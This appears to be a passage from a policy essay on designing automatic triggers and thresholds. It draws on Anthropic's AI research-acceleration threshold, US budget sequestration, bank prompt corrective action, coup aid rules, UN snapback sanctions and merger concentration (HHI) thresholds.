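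The same problem arose with automated research. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for AI research ability, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it wanted. It had therefore promised a report on sabotage risks for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. A report takes little effort, so the cut-off formula would lead to the same policy.

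Anthropic's early-warning threshold was numerical, a doubling of the pace of progress, but it was still unclear whether the company had crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had done so by July 15. Zinner reports that by METR's calculation the company's private figures implied a factor of 1.97, so an error of 2 percent would change the verdict. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by then. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's public report on progress up to October and concluded that it had.

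Choosing which quantity must double matters even more than how it is measured. Cotra estimates that doubling the overall pace of progress requires making researchers' labour at least four to nine times as productive, because progress also depends on computing power. A threshold set at a doubling of productivity would be reached much earlier. Anthropic clarified in April that its threshold refers to the pace of progress, after readers noticed that the wording allowed both meanings.

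### Ways to make a threshold more reliable

The simplest remedy is a buffer, which sets the threshold below the level that matters. It should cover the growth expected before the response takes effect and the likely measurement error. Estimating it can be difficult. An early version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* called for a sixfold scaling buffer, but the company admitted in 2024 that its tests in one area were not designed to establish that buffer and that it could not confidently predict such a margin with its techniques. A later version allowed lighter safeguards only for models "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, which leaves the size of the buffer to judgement.

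Using several indicators reduces errors without moving the threshold. Suppose a monitor has two indicators, each as accurate as the one in the first example, and their errors are independent:

| Alarm when | Dangerous cases caught | Harmless cases flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator crosses | 90% | 5% | 27% |
| Either of two crosses | 99% | 9.75% | 17% |
| Both cross | 81% | 0.25% | 87% |

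Disclosure could start when either indicator crosses its threshold, and a break-up case could start when both do. Two indicators are also harder to game than one. Using two helps less if they share a source, because two figures from the same company's accounts may be wrong together.

Expert judgement can catch what every indicator misses, such as a developer whose power comes from an unusual contract. It is also the remedy most exposed to pressure, especially when the expert works for the company being examined. Outside experts help only if they can show their evidence. Cotra notes that most of the evidence METR found most informative was redacted from its public report on Anthropic.

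Separate on and off levels keep a response from starting and stopping with every small change. Suppose a company's true share is exactly at a 40 percent threshold, and each quarterly measurement is equally likely to come out above or below it. Four measurements in a row have only a 1 in 8 chance of falling on the same side. If the duty starts at 40 percent and ends only below 30, these errors no longer switch it off. However, a company caught by mistake stays under the duty for longer. For fallback capacity, the off level could require several successful drills, since one good result may not mean that the staff have recovered their skills.

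Review is the only way to deal with a proxy that is going out of date. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose regular reviews of the EU's computing threshold. The Commission already has a duty to amend the threshold, but there is no fixed date for doing so, which makes it easy to postpone. A formula can handle predictable change. The American merger threshold, for example, has risen with national output since 2005. A formula would not work well for training computation while estimates of yearly efficiency gains range from 3-fold to 60-fold, because corrections based on the lowest and highest estimates would differ by a factor of 400 after two years.

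Every review is also a chance to weaken the threshold. Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, saying that the new wording tracked the danger better. Outsiders may find it hard to tell such a correction from a weakening, particularly when a model is close to the threshold. Fixing the review dates in advance makes it easier to notice when someone changes a threshold just before an indicator reaches it.

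## How automatic a trigger can be

After an indicator crosses its threshold, someone usually still has to act, and triggers differ in how much they leave to that person. A simple way to compare triggers is to ask what happens if nobody acts.

| Type of trigger | If nobody acts | How to avoid the response |
|---|---|---|
| Self-executing response | The response happens | Change the law |
| Response unless someone votes to stop it | The response happens after a waiting period | Win the vote |
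| Rebuttable presumption | The response applies to the affected party | Disprove the presumption |
| Duty to decide by a date | An official misses a legal deadline | Decide against responding |
| Duty to explain inaction | An official owes an explanation | Give a reason |
| Duty to consult | An official owes a meeting | Hold the meeting and change nothing |

The stock market's trading halt is self-executing. The AI Act's computing threshold creates a rebuttable presumption, as do market-share tests in merger law.

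Suppose a response needs the consent of two chambers and a president, and each has an even chance of supporting it. If they decide independently, the response goes ahead one time in eight. If all three must instead agree to stop it, it goes ahead seven times in eight. But if the three always want the same thing, it goes ahead half the time under either rule. Making the response the default therefore helps most when the people who could stop it disagree.

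### Automatic budget cuts in the United States

The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985 set a maximum federal deficit for each year, falling from $171.9 billion in fiscal 1986 to zero in 1991. If the forecast deficit exceeded the limit, the president had to order cuts, half from defence and half from other programmes, unless Congress found the savings first. For most years, the law allowed an excess of $10 billion before the cuts began. It exempted Social Security and many other programmes, and Congress could suspend the limits in a recession. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Origins of the Sequester*, most policymakers did not want the cuts to happen. Senator Phil Gramm later said the threat was meant to force a compromise.

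The drafters gave the final calculation to the Comptroller General, the head of Congress's audit agency. A congressman who had voted against the law sued within hours of its signing. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the Comptroller General could not do this job, because deciding what to cut means carrying out a law, which is the executive's role. Only Congress could start the process of removing the Comptroller General, and the Court reasoned that his fear of dismissal would in effect give Congress control of the cuts.

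The law had a fallback in case of such a ruling, but it required Congress to vote *for* the cuts. Congress approved the 1986 cuts ten days after the ruling, when they had already been in force for months. But in August 1987, when the next year's deficit was forecast to be $45.4 billion over the limit, both chambers put off the vote until they had rewritten the law. The new version raised that year's limit from $108 billion to $144 billion and moved the deadline for a balanced budget from 1991 to 1993. It also made the cuts automatic again, this time on a report from the president's budget director. That satisfied the Constitution, but the monitor now worked for a president who had his own budget to defend.

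The results, in billions of dollars, come from the Congressional Research Service's *Sequestration Procedures Under the 1985 Balanced Budget Act*, a history by Congress's research staff:

| Fiscal year | Original limit | Limit in force | Deciding forecast | Actual deficit | Automatic cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 171.9 | 171.9 | 220.5 | 221.2 | 11.7, kept |
| 1987 | 144 | 144 | 151 | about 149 | none |
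| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 164.0 | 155.1 | 20.0, cancelled after two months |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 145.5 | about 153 | none |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 116.1 | 220.4 | 16.1, reduced to 4.55 |

In both years without cuts, the forecast was just below the level that would have triggered them, by $3 billion in 1987 and $0.5 billion in 1989. This was partly by design, since Congress could avoid the cuts by saving just enough. But the forecast was also easy to influence. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011) explains that the law relied on a single snapshot taken in August. Congress could delay a payment until after the period the snapshot covered, or sell an asset and count the proceeds, without changing the long-term deficit. Nothing happened if the actual deficit turned out higher than forecast. In December 1989, Congress reduced that year's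 cuts because the forecast had supposedly fallen below the trigger level. A few weeks later the budget office raised the forecast to $122 billion, and the actual deficit was almost $100 billion above that, partly because of the cost of rescuing failed savings banks.

Only the 1986 cuts were left fully in place. The deficit was $48.6 billion over the limit that year, but the law capped the cuts at $11.7 billion, and Congress knew the amount when it passed the law. Later cuts had to remove the whole excess. By October 1990, that meant cutting non-exempt defence programmes by 34.7 percent and other non-exempt programmes by 31.6 percent, a total of $83.4 billion. President Bush and Congress instead agreed on a five-year plan to save about $500 billion and replaced the system of deficit limits.

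The Bipartisan Policy Center argues that the threat of automatic cuts forced the 1990 agreement, which helped produce the balanced budgets of the late 1990s. The threat also helped bring about the agreement that replaced the 1988 cuts. That agreement saved about $34 billion in its first year, more than the $20 billion in cuts it cancelled. However, the stock market had crashed the day before the president first ordered those cuts, which gave the negotiators another reason to agree.

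The 1990 law controlled Congress's decisions rather than their outcomes. It capped the spending that Congress approves each year and required Congress to offset new benefits or tax cuts with savings elsewhere. A breach led to cuts in the category that had caused it. Legislators could no longer blame a recession for a breach, but they could still change the tally used to detect one. The offset rule never produced any automatic cuts. In 2000, when $10.5 billion in cuts was due, Congress told the budget director to reset the balance to zero, and in 2002 it cleared all remaining balances.

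### Closing banks before they run out of capital

The savings bank failures also led Congress to limit bank regulators' discretion. *Bank Supervision* (1991), a report by the audit agency now called the Government Accountability Office, examined 72 cases of banks struggling to meet minimum capital standards. In about half of them, supervision had neither raised the bank's capital nor fixed the cause of the problem. Regulators had a wide choice of penalties but preferred to work with banks informally.

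A law passed later that year introduced *prompt corrective action*, which ties the regulators' steps to a bank's capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors and their insurer do. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) sets out the thresholds in force at the time. A well-capitalised bank held capital of at least 10 percent of its assets, with risky assets counting for more. Below 8 percent it was undercapitalised and had to carry out a plan to rebuild its capital, and below 6 percent it was significantly undercapitalised. Two other ratios had their own thresholds, and a bank that fell short on any of the three was placed in the lower category. If a bank's tangible equity, which leaves out most intangible assets such as goodwill, fell to 2 percent of its total assets, regulators generally had to close it within 90 days.

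The financial crisis tested these rules on a large scale. Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks became undercapitalised or worse. Of these, 270 failed, 223 were still in trouble at the end of the period, 46 were dissolved at little or no cost to the deposit insurance fund, and only 30 had recovered. All 270 failures cost the fund money, although preventing such losses was a main purpose of the law. The median loss was 27.7 percent of a bank's assets, compared with 29.1 percent for the 25 banks that failed without crossing a threshold first. After allowing for the banks' condition, GAO estimated that the process reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, but this difference was not statistically significant.

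That comparison leaves out any effect on banks that stayed above the thresholds. Regulators told GAO that many banks hold extra capital to stay well above them. They also said that the 90-day rule helped state officials close banks despite heavy pressure to wait, and gave buyers time to inspect a failing bank, which raised their bids. So the trigger probably did some good that GAO's figures could not measure, but it did not prevent expensive failures.

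The main problem was that capital falls late, because a bank reports its losses only after its loans have gone bad. By then it may be beyond rescue. Regulators often knew much earlier that a bank was in trouble. Of 252 failed banks that GAO reviewed, 82.5 percent had been on a watch list within two years of failing, and the median time between listing and failure was 631 days. But a watch list did not oblige anyone to act, and regulators often did nothing until the last days. GAO recommended that regulators consider triggers based on other signs of trouble, such as bad loans or a shortage of assets that a bank can sell quickly. The regulators set up a working group and decided not to ask Congress for such triggers.

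Silicon Valley Bank showed the same weakness in 2023. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) reports that the bank's parent company had a core capital ratio of 12 percent at the end of 2022, above the average for banks of similar size. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. It classified most of them as bonds it would hold until they matured, so their losses did not reduce its reported capital. *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), by the Federal Reserve's inspector general, puts these losses at about $15.2 billion, against total equity of $15.5 billion. Deducting them would have left $0.3 billion, or about 0.1 percent of the bank's $209 billion in assets, far below the 2 percent closure threshold.

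The accounting rule makes some sense, because a bank that holds such bonds until they mature gets its money back. But it can hold them only if depositors stay, and 94 percent of this bank's deposits were uninsured. Customers withdrew $42 billion on March 9, 2023, and asked for another $100 billion the next day, when California's regulator closed the bank. The Federal Reserve had started work on an enforcement action in 2022 but, GAO noted, did not finish it in time.

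Congress had tried to fix this with a 2010 law that required the Federal Reserve to create early triggers for large banks based on more than capital. The Federal Reserve proposed a rule in 2012 but, as of GAO's 2024 report, had never finalised it. Its officials defended discretion, saying it lets examiners adapt to each bank. Officials at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises some banks, added that the warning signs of past crises might not apply to the next one.

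The FDIC adopted a milder trigger in August 2023. If a bank has not corrected a serious problem by the end of an examination cycle, the examiner must consider an enforcement action and justify in writing any decision that none is needed. Signature Bank, which failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank, had left problems with its cash planning uncorrected since 2018. The new rule would have required its examiners to consider acting as early as 2019, but GAO could not tell whether they would have acted. The FDIC has said it intends to require escalation.

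### The coup that the United States did not declare

A trigger can also depend on a word, such as "coup", instead of a number. As written, the yearly law that funds American foreign aid comes close to an automatic response. It bars most assistance to a government after a coup in which the military removes the elected leader or plays a decisive role in the removal. Aid can resume once an elected government takes office. In 2013, the law contained no general waiver for the president.

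On July 3, 2013, the Egyptian army removed the elected president, Mohamed Morsi, and suspended the constitution. Egypt received about $1.3 billion a year in American military aid, which Washington saw as supporting Egypt's peace with Israel. Later that month, the Obama administration told Congress that the law did not require the administration to determine whether a coup had taken place, and that it would not do so. Without a determination, the ban did not apply, so the administration never had to argue that the army's action was not a coup.

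In October 2013, the administration held back some cash aid and some weapons, including fighter jets and tanks, as a matter of policy, and it released the weapons in 2015. The administration therefore chose both the size of the penalty and when it ended, which the law was supposed to settle in advance. Supporters of discretion could still call this a sensible middle course, because the law provided only for a complete ban.

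The rule had more effect in Niger, where the presidential guard detained President Mohamed Bazoum on July 26, 2023. The United States paused some aid in August and formally determined on October 10, 76 days after Bazoum's detention, that a coup had taken place. It then suspended about $200 million in assistance. By then, diplomats had little hope of restoring Bazoum, so delaying the determination no longer gave them much leverage. The determination also had fewer drawbacks than it would have had in Egypt. Congress had recently allowed the secretary of state to exempt individual programmes for reasons of national security, and American troops stayed in Niger until its new rulers ordered them out in 2024.

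Two cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations, but in both the law set no deadline for the determination. A competition authority could likewise avoid a trigger based on frontier concentration by never deciding which models count as frontier. One remedy is to count the threshold as crossed if the authority has not decided within a fixed period, such as 60 days.

### Sanctions that return unless the Security Council votes

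The UN Security Council normally needs nine of its fifteen votes to impose sanctions, and any of its five permanent members can veto them. The United States and its European allies wanted to be able to restore UN sanctions if Iran broke the 2015 nuclear agreement, but they expected Russia or China to protect Iran. Resolution 2231 therefore reversed the effect of the veto. Any state taking part in the agreement could notify the Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance", and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council adopted a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could no longer block the sanctions by themselves.

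The trigger required no agreed measurement, because it depended on what the complaining state believed. By 2025, such a measurement was hardly needed to show that Iran had exceeded the agreement's limits. Inspectors estimated that it held more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, while the limit was 3.67 percent. Iran replied that it had exceeded the limits only after the United States abandoned the agreement in 2018.

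France, Germany and the United Kingdom notified the Council on August 28, 2025. On September 19, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received four votes in favour and nine against, with two abstentions. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the sanctions by six months failed by the same vote. The sanctions returned on September 28. Both resolutions fell well short of the nine votes needed to pass, so nobody had to use the reversed veto, but the rule had required Iran's supporters to find a majority.

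The right to restore the sanctions was also due to expire with the resolution on October 18, so the three governments could not keep threatening to use it indefinitely. They gave notice 51 days before the deadline. An expiry date can thus push a reluctant enforcer to act, although the other side also knows how long it has to hold out.

Iran, Russia and China rejected the result. They argued that the European states' notice had no legal effect because those states had broken their own promises under the agreement and had not followed its dispute procedure. The Europeans answered that they had started that procedure in January 2020 and had tried to settle the matter since then. The EU and the United Kingdom restored their sanctions. Russia and China said the UN measures did not bind them, and objected to reviving the committee and expert panel that had overseen those measures.

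An earlier attempt had failed because of a dispute over who could start the process. In August 2020, the United States gave notice under the same resolution, which still listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members objected that the United States had left the agreement two years before, and the Council's president took no action. The American government declared the sanctions restored, but almost every other country ignored the declaration. The number of governments that accepted the sender's right to give notice mattered more than the wording of the two notices.

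### Where the pressure moves

When lawmakers make one step automatic, people who want to avoid the response turn to whichever step still depends on a decision. In the American budget, the cuts followed from a forecast, so people who wanted to avoid them targeted the forecast and then the law itself, which Congress rewrote in 1987 and replaced in 1990. In Egypt's case, the facts were public and the penalty was fixed, so only the determination still depended on a decision. Russia and China could not stop the UN sanctions from returning, so they contested the sanctions and refused to apply them. In bank supervision, the measurement failed. Silicon Valley Bank did not need to hide anything, because the rules already left its largest losses out of the indicator.

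Each of these gaps needs a different fix. A monitor of frontier concentration could use electricity and chip sales records to check how much computing power companies report, and revise its figures when the forecast turns out wrong. A deadline after which silence counts as a yes would protect the determination. The delay that Kydland and Prescott suggested for rule changes would help protect the law. The response is hardest to protect when other governments have to carry it out, because no vote can force them to.

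A reversed vote, in which the response goes ahead unless a vote stops it, would work poorly for electoral competition if the national parliament held the vote. A governing party with a secure majority could stop the response as easily as Congress cancelled its own cuts. An outside body would have to hold the vote, preferably one whose members have conflicting interests, as in the Security Council. The EU is an outside body, but its Article 7 procedure against member states that breach its basic values still requires those who want to act to find the votes.

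The size of the response matters as much as the voting rule. Congress accepted a capped cut of $11.7 billion and abandoned one of $83.4 billion. Requiring a hospital to disclose that it failed a fallback drill is a small enough burden to be automatic. Breaking up an AI company is too large a step, and a law that made it automatic would give everyone who depends on the company a reason to dispute the market share or repeal the law. A law that required a decision by a fixed date, and paused acquisitions until then, would be less automatic but more likely to survive its first use.

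## Market-share and size thresholds in competition law

Competition law has the longest record of tying a legal response to a measure of economic power. Since 1963, American courts have presumed that a merger is illegal if it concentrates a market too much, and companies have had strong reasons to contest that presumption. More recently, the European Union has added thresholds based on company size that apply even without a merger.

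### Measuring concentration

The usual indicator is the *Herfindahl-Hirschman index* (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares of all the firms in a market. It is close to zero when there are many tiny firms and reaches 10,000 under a monopoly. Suppose six firms have shares of 30, 20, 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent. Then

$$30^2 + 20^2 + 20^2 + 15^2 + 10^2 + 5^2 = 2{,}050.$$

If the firms with 15 and 5 percent merge, the index becomes

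$$30^2 + 20^2 + 20^2 + 20^2 + 10^2 = 2{,}200.$$

The rise of 150 depends only on the market shares of the two merging firms. If their shares are $a$ and $b$, the rise is $(a+b)^2 - a^2 - b^2 = 2ab$, which here is $2 \times 15 \times 5$.

*Guideline 1* of the 2023 merger guidelines from the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sets two thresholds. The agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it leaves the HHI above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100. They also presume this if the merged firm has more than 30 percent of the market and the HHI rises by more than 100. The merger in the example crosses the first threshold.

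The result depends heavily on which products count as the market. If the six firms make expensive ice cream and a judge decides that cheap ice cream belongs in the same market, the market might be five times as large. The merging firms would then have 3 and 1 percent, and their merger would add only 6 points. To draw the boundary, the agencies mainly use the "hypothetical monopolist test", in which they ask whether a single seller of a group of products could profitably raise their price, usually by 5 percent. If too many customers would switch to something else, the group is too narrow.

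### How the burden of proof shifts

The Clayton Act of 1914 prohibits mergers whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". Proving what a merger may do is difficult, and in *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963) the Supreme Court gave the government a shortcut. Two banks with about 20 and 15 percent of the local market wanted to merge. The California Law Revision Commission's *Draft Language Options for Mergers and Acquisitions and Additional Public Comment* (2026) quotes the Court's rule that a merger producing an undue market share and a significant increase in concentration is "so inherently likely to lessen competition substantially that it must be enjoined", unless evidence clearly shows otherwise. The Court found that 30 percent was an undue share but did not specify the minimum.

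Two later decisions made this *structural presumption* easier to rebut. In *General Dynamics* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld a merger of coal producers with high shares of past sales. One of them had already promised most of its reserves to customers under long-term contracts, so it had little coal left to compete with. In *Baker Hughes* (1990), a federal appeals court allowed a merger of drilling-rig makers that raised the HHI from about 2,900 to 4,300. It rejected the government's view that the companies had to make a "clear" showing that the merger was harmless. A case now goes through three steps:

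1. The government defines a market and shows that the merger would concentrate it too much. If the companies had no answer, the government would win.
2. The companies produce evidence that the shares exaggerate the danger, for example because new rivals could easily enter or because the merger would cut costs. The higher the concentration, the more evidence they need.
3. The government answers that evidence and has to persuade the judge that the merger is likely to harm competition. This burden of persuasion never leaves the government.

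The concentration measures and thresholds have changed since 1963, but Hovenkamp and Shapiro, in *Horizontal Mergers, Market Structure, and Burdens of Proof*, find the basic approach intact. When a merger crosses the threshold, the companies must rebut a presumption that it will harm competition, but they can still win. A group of states established the presumption against T-Mobile's purchase of Sprint, which reduced four national mobile networks to three, but lost after the judge accepted the companies' claims about cost savings and their plan to sell some assets.

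### A threshold that followed its enforcers

The agencies set the thresholds in guidelines, which they can change without an act of Congress. The table shows how each version would treat a merger between two of seven equal-sized firms, which raises the HHI by 408 points, to 1,837.

| Guidelines | Presumption of harm | Seven equal firms to six |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | Based mainly on the two firms' shares, such as 5% buying 5% | Over the threshold |
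| 1982 and 1992 | HHI above 1,800 and a rise above 100 | Over |
| 2010 | HHI above 2,500 and a rise above 200 | Under |
| 2023 | HHI above 1,800, or a share above 30%, and a rise above 100 | Over |

Nocke and Whinston (2022) note in *Concentration Thresholds for Horizontal Mergers* that the agencies never clearly explained the economic basis for the 1968 or 1982 thresholds. The agencies did explain the 2010 change, which was meant to bring the thresholds closer to their actual practice.

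Enforcement had weakened. The economist Kwoka reports in *Structural presumption in U.S. merger control policy would strengthen modern antitrust enforcement* that, in markets with five to eight significant competitors, the FTC challenged more than a third of the mergers it investigated between 1996 and 2003, a sixth from 2004 to 2007, and none from 2008 to 2011. The agencies could simply stop acting near the threshold and later move it, whereas Congress had to rewrite a law to escape its own deficit limits.

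The agencies returned to the older numbers in 2023, citing experience and evidence gathered since 2010. Shapiro (2024), in *Evolution of the Merger Guidelines*, objects that they did not identify the evidence. He helped write the 2010 version, so he is not neutral, but he has a good point about the new 30 percent rule. The agencies base it on *Philadelphia National Bank*, where the HHI rose by about 600. Under the new rule, a firm with 30 percent of a market triggers the presumption by buying one with 2 percent, which raises the HHI by only 120.

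Shapiro also doubts that lower thresholds change much, because the government rarely goes to court near them. In mergers litigated between 2000 and 2010, when the threshold was 1,800, the HHI after the merger would have averaged 6,535. In the following decade the average was 5,805. More recently, the government stopped Penguin Random House from buying Simon & Schuster, which would have raised the HHI by 891 to 3,111. It failed to stop a merger of sugar refiners that, by its own figures, raised the HHI by more than 800 to over 2,800. The numbers were similar, but in the sugar case the judge rejected the government's definition of the market.

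The threshold has more influence on which mergers the agencies examine than on which they challenge. Of 1,359 mergers that the FTC investigated in depth between 1996 and 2011, only 29 raised the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) by less than 100 points. Nocke and Whinston give the results in an online appendix. In markets with an HHI between 1,800 and 1,999, the FTC tried to block or modify five of the nine investigated mergers that raised the index by 100 to 199 points. The other four went ahead unchanged despite crossing the threshold.

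The 2023 thresholds remained in use after a change of government. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson kept them in February 2025, arguing that constant change "undermines agency credibility", as the FTC reported. The Department of Justice said it would use them "until further notice", and Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) says they were still shaping enforcement in July. A court also relied on them when it stopped the supermarket chains Kroger and Albertsons from merging, although the companies' expert had called them "unreasonably low".

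The EU's merger guidelines, in force since 2004, use the HHI mainly to identify mergers that are unlikely to be a problem. These include mergers that leave the HHI below 1,000, or that raise it by less than 150 in a market where it is above 2,000. The European Commission published a draft replacement in 2026. In Law360's *EU Merger Overhaul Gives New Weight To Deal Efficiencies*, lawyers at Slaughter and May call the draft a recalibration that favours innovation and investment. In September, Law360's *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul* reported that the Commission planned to finish it by the end of the year.

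### Does a high HHI predict harm?

Kwoka compared about 40 studies of price changes after particular mergers. Prices rose after every merger that left five or fewer significant competitors, 80 percent of those that left six, and half of those that left seven. This supports a threshold near the 2023 level, at which a merger between two of seven equal firms triggers the presumption.

However, the 40 mergers are split among several groups, so each group contains only a few. The authorities allowed all of them and economists chose which to study, so the percentages may not hold for mergers in general. Shapiro considers such studies far too imprecise to justify one HHI threshold over another. The studies are better evidence that the agencies had been too lenient in moderately concentrated markets than that 1,800 is the right threshold.

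Nocke and Whinston asked whether the level of the HHI or the change in it predicts harm. A merged firm can raise the price of one product because some of the customers it loses will buy its other product. How much it gains this way depends on the two merging firms, and hardly at all on how their rivals divide the rest of the market. Lower costs push prices the other way. In one standard model, if two firms each have a share $s$, the percentage by which the merger must cut their costs to leave consumers no worse off is

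$$\phi = \frac{1}{\varepsilon - 1}\cdot\frac{s}{1-2s},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the percentage of its sales that a firm loses when it raises its price by 1 percent. With $\varepsilon = 5$, two firms with 10 percent each need to save 3.1 percent, and two firms with 20 percent each need to save 8.3 percent. The rivals' shares do not appear in the formula.

They then tested this on American beer, using an existing model of what drinkers buy when prices change. Pairing five brewers in each of 39 local markets gave 390 hypothetical mergers. In one version of the model, an extra 100 points in the rise of the HHI increased the required saving by 3.15 percentage points, while an extra 1,000 points in its level increased the saving by only 0.35 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. If mergers save 3 percent, the best simple rule would ignore the level of the HHI and block mergers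 that raise it by more than a threshold between 113 and 181 points. *Concentration-Based Inference for Evaluating Horizontal Mergers*, by the FTC economist Koh (2024), derives a similar result, that harm to consumers is approximately proportional to the change in the HHI.

Wohlleben and Bernardini (2025), in *The structural presumption in the 2023 US Merger Guidelines*, tested the thresholds by simulating 30,000 markets with four to nine firms each. They randomly drew the firms' sizes and profit margins and the customers' sensitivity to price. In each market, two randomly chosen firms merged and saved up to 5 percent of their costs. The researchers then used a model of price competition to calculate the new prices. They counted a merger as beneficial if prices fell and harmful if prices rose by at least 2 percent.

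| Rule | All mergers flagged | Beneficial mergers flagged | Harmful mergers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 thresholds | 38.5% | 14.5% | 2.7% |
| 2023 thresholds | 77.7% | 53.1% | 0.03% |
| Rise above 200, any level | 58.2% | 32.8% | 0% |

The 2023 thresholds miss almost no harmful mergers but flag more than half of the beneficial ones. That is acceptable if a flag leads only to a closer look, but not if it leads to a ban. The agencies also have to consider their workload. Ferguson (2025), in *Merger Guidelines*, says they are usually notified of 35 to 50 deals a week. When Wohlleben and Bernardini assumed that firms compete on quantity instead of price, the 2023 thresholds flagged 29.6 percent of beneficial mergers and missed 1.1 percent of harmful ones. The rule based only on the rise again did better on both counts, flagging 8.1 percent of beneficial mergers and missing 0.9 percent of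 harmful ones.

The simulation somewhat favours that rule because its main model assumes that customers who leave a product spread across its rivals in proportion to the rivals' market shares. Nocke and Whinston used this assumption, among others, to prove that the level does not matter. Real companies also choose their merger partners. Still, the beer study used a less restrictive model of demand and reached much the same conclusion.

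The usual defence of the HHI level is that a few large firms can more easily keep prices high together. Kwoka considers such coordination predictable once few enough firms remain. Wohlleben and Bernardini found little support for using the HHI this way. In their model, most mergers made coordination harder to sustain, because the remaining firms were less alike and some had less to lose by ceasing to coordinate. They admit that economists have not settled how firms coordinate, so this part of their study is weaker.

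These findings pose a problem for a trigger based on frontier concentration, such as an HHI for frontier AI. It would have to use the level of concentration because there may be no merger to measure. But the studies examine prices shortly after a merger. None tests whether a high level of concentration makes a company's position harder to undo, which is what the designers of such a trigger would need to know.

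### Companies that grow without merging

Suppose the largest firm in the first example doubles its share from 30 to 60 percent by winning customers, and its rivals shrink in proportion. The HHI rises from 2,050 to almost 4,000. A merger with the same effect would be far over the threshold, but the presumption does not apply because nobody has merged. The agencies would not receive a notification either. In 2026, companies generally have to report deals worth more than $133.9 million, subject to further tests for those up to $535.5 million, and Chambers notes that market share is not among the criteria.

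American law prohibits monopolisation, but a large market share is not enough to prove it. The government must also show that the company gained or kept its power by excluding rivals, not just by having a better product. Google had about 90 percent of the market for general internet search when the Department of Justice sued it in 2020. The government won in 2024 because Google had paid phone makers and browser companies to make it their default search engine. In 2025, the judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser.

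The FTC's case against Meta shows how hard it is to revisit mergers that looked small at the time. Meta bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, and the FTC later sued to undo both purchases. In November 2025, a judge ruled that the agency had not proved that Meta had a monopoly. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

### Two proposals to break up concentrated industries

American reformers have twice proposed a trigger that would have applied to such growth. President Johnson appointed a task force on antitrust policy under Phil Neal, the dean of the University of Chicago Law School. Its 1968 report contained a draft Concentrated Industries Act, which would have covered large industries in which four or fewer firms had held at least 70 percent of sales for most of a decade. A firm with more than 15 percent of such an industry would have had to reduce its share to 12 percent or less. The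 government would not have needed to prove misconduct, which is why lawyers call such proposals *no-fault deconcentration*. A firm would have been exempt if it showed that splitting it would destroy substantial economies of scale.

In the six-firm example, the four largest firms have 85 percent of the market. If that lasted long enough and the industry was large enough, the three firms with 30, 20 and 20 percent would all have to shrink.

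Senator Philip Hart's Industrial Reorganization Act, introduced in 1972 and again in 1973, had lower thresholds. It presumed monopoly power if any one of three conditions held:

- Four or fewer companies made at least half of an industry's sales in one of the last three years.
- A company earned more than 15 percent a year after tax on its net worth for five consecutive years out of the last seven.
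- There had been no substantial price competition for three consecutive years out of the last five.

A company could defend itself by showing that its power came only from valid patents or that a break-up would sacrifice substantial economies. The bill also created a special commission and a special court, and required the commission to study seven industries first, including cars, steel, energy, chemicals and computers.

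Neither proposal became law. Johnson's term was almost over when Neal's group reported, and his administration did not publish the group's work. Richard Nixon's task force, under the economist George Stigler, did not support breaking up companies on the basis of concentration. Hart's bill got hearings but never reached a Senate floor vote. The bill's long list of target industries gave much of American big business a reason to oppose it.

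The economic argument was changing too. Supporters of the proposals cited studies in which concentrated industries earned higher profits as a sign of weak competition. In 1973, the economist Harold Demsetz argued that if some firms are simply more efficient, they will both grow large and earn more, and breaking them up will raise costs. The proposals' exceptions for economies of scale were supposed to address this, but they left companies to prove in court how much a break-up would cost. Supporters could not show that a 70 or 50 percent share usually meant harm, and by the late 1970s the proposals had lost most of their support among economists.

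### The EU's gatekeeper test

The EU's Digital Markets Act also applies to companies that have grown without merging, but its response is much milder than a break-up. It imposes duties on *gatekeepers*, companies that control important services between businesses and their customers, such as app stores and social networks. The Act presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets three conditions:

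- It had EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year, and offers the service in at least three member states.
- The service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.
- It had that many users in each of the last three years.

The company must notify the Commission within two months of meeting the conditions, and the Commission then has 45 working days to designate it. A designated company has six months to comply. For example, it may not rank its own products above rivals' products, and it must let businesses use the data they generate on its service. Fines can reach 10 percent of worldwide turnover, and the Commission can order a break-up only after repeated violations. The Commission must review each designation at least every three years.

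This procedure is quick because it doesn't require the Commission to define a market or prove harm. The first six companies notified the Commission in July 2023, and it designated them in September. The US search case against Google took almost five years from complaint to remedy.

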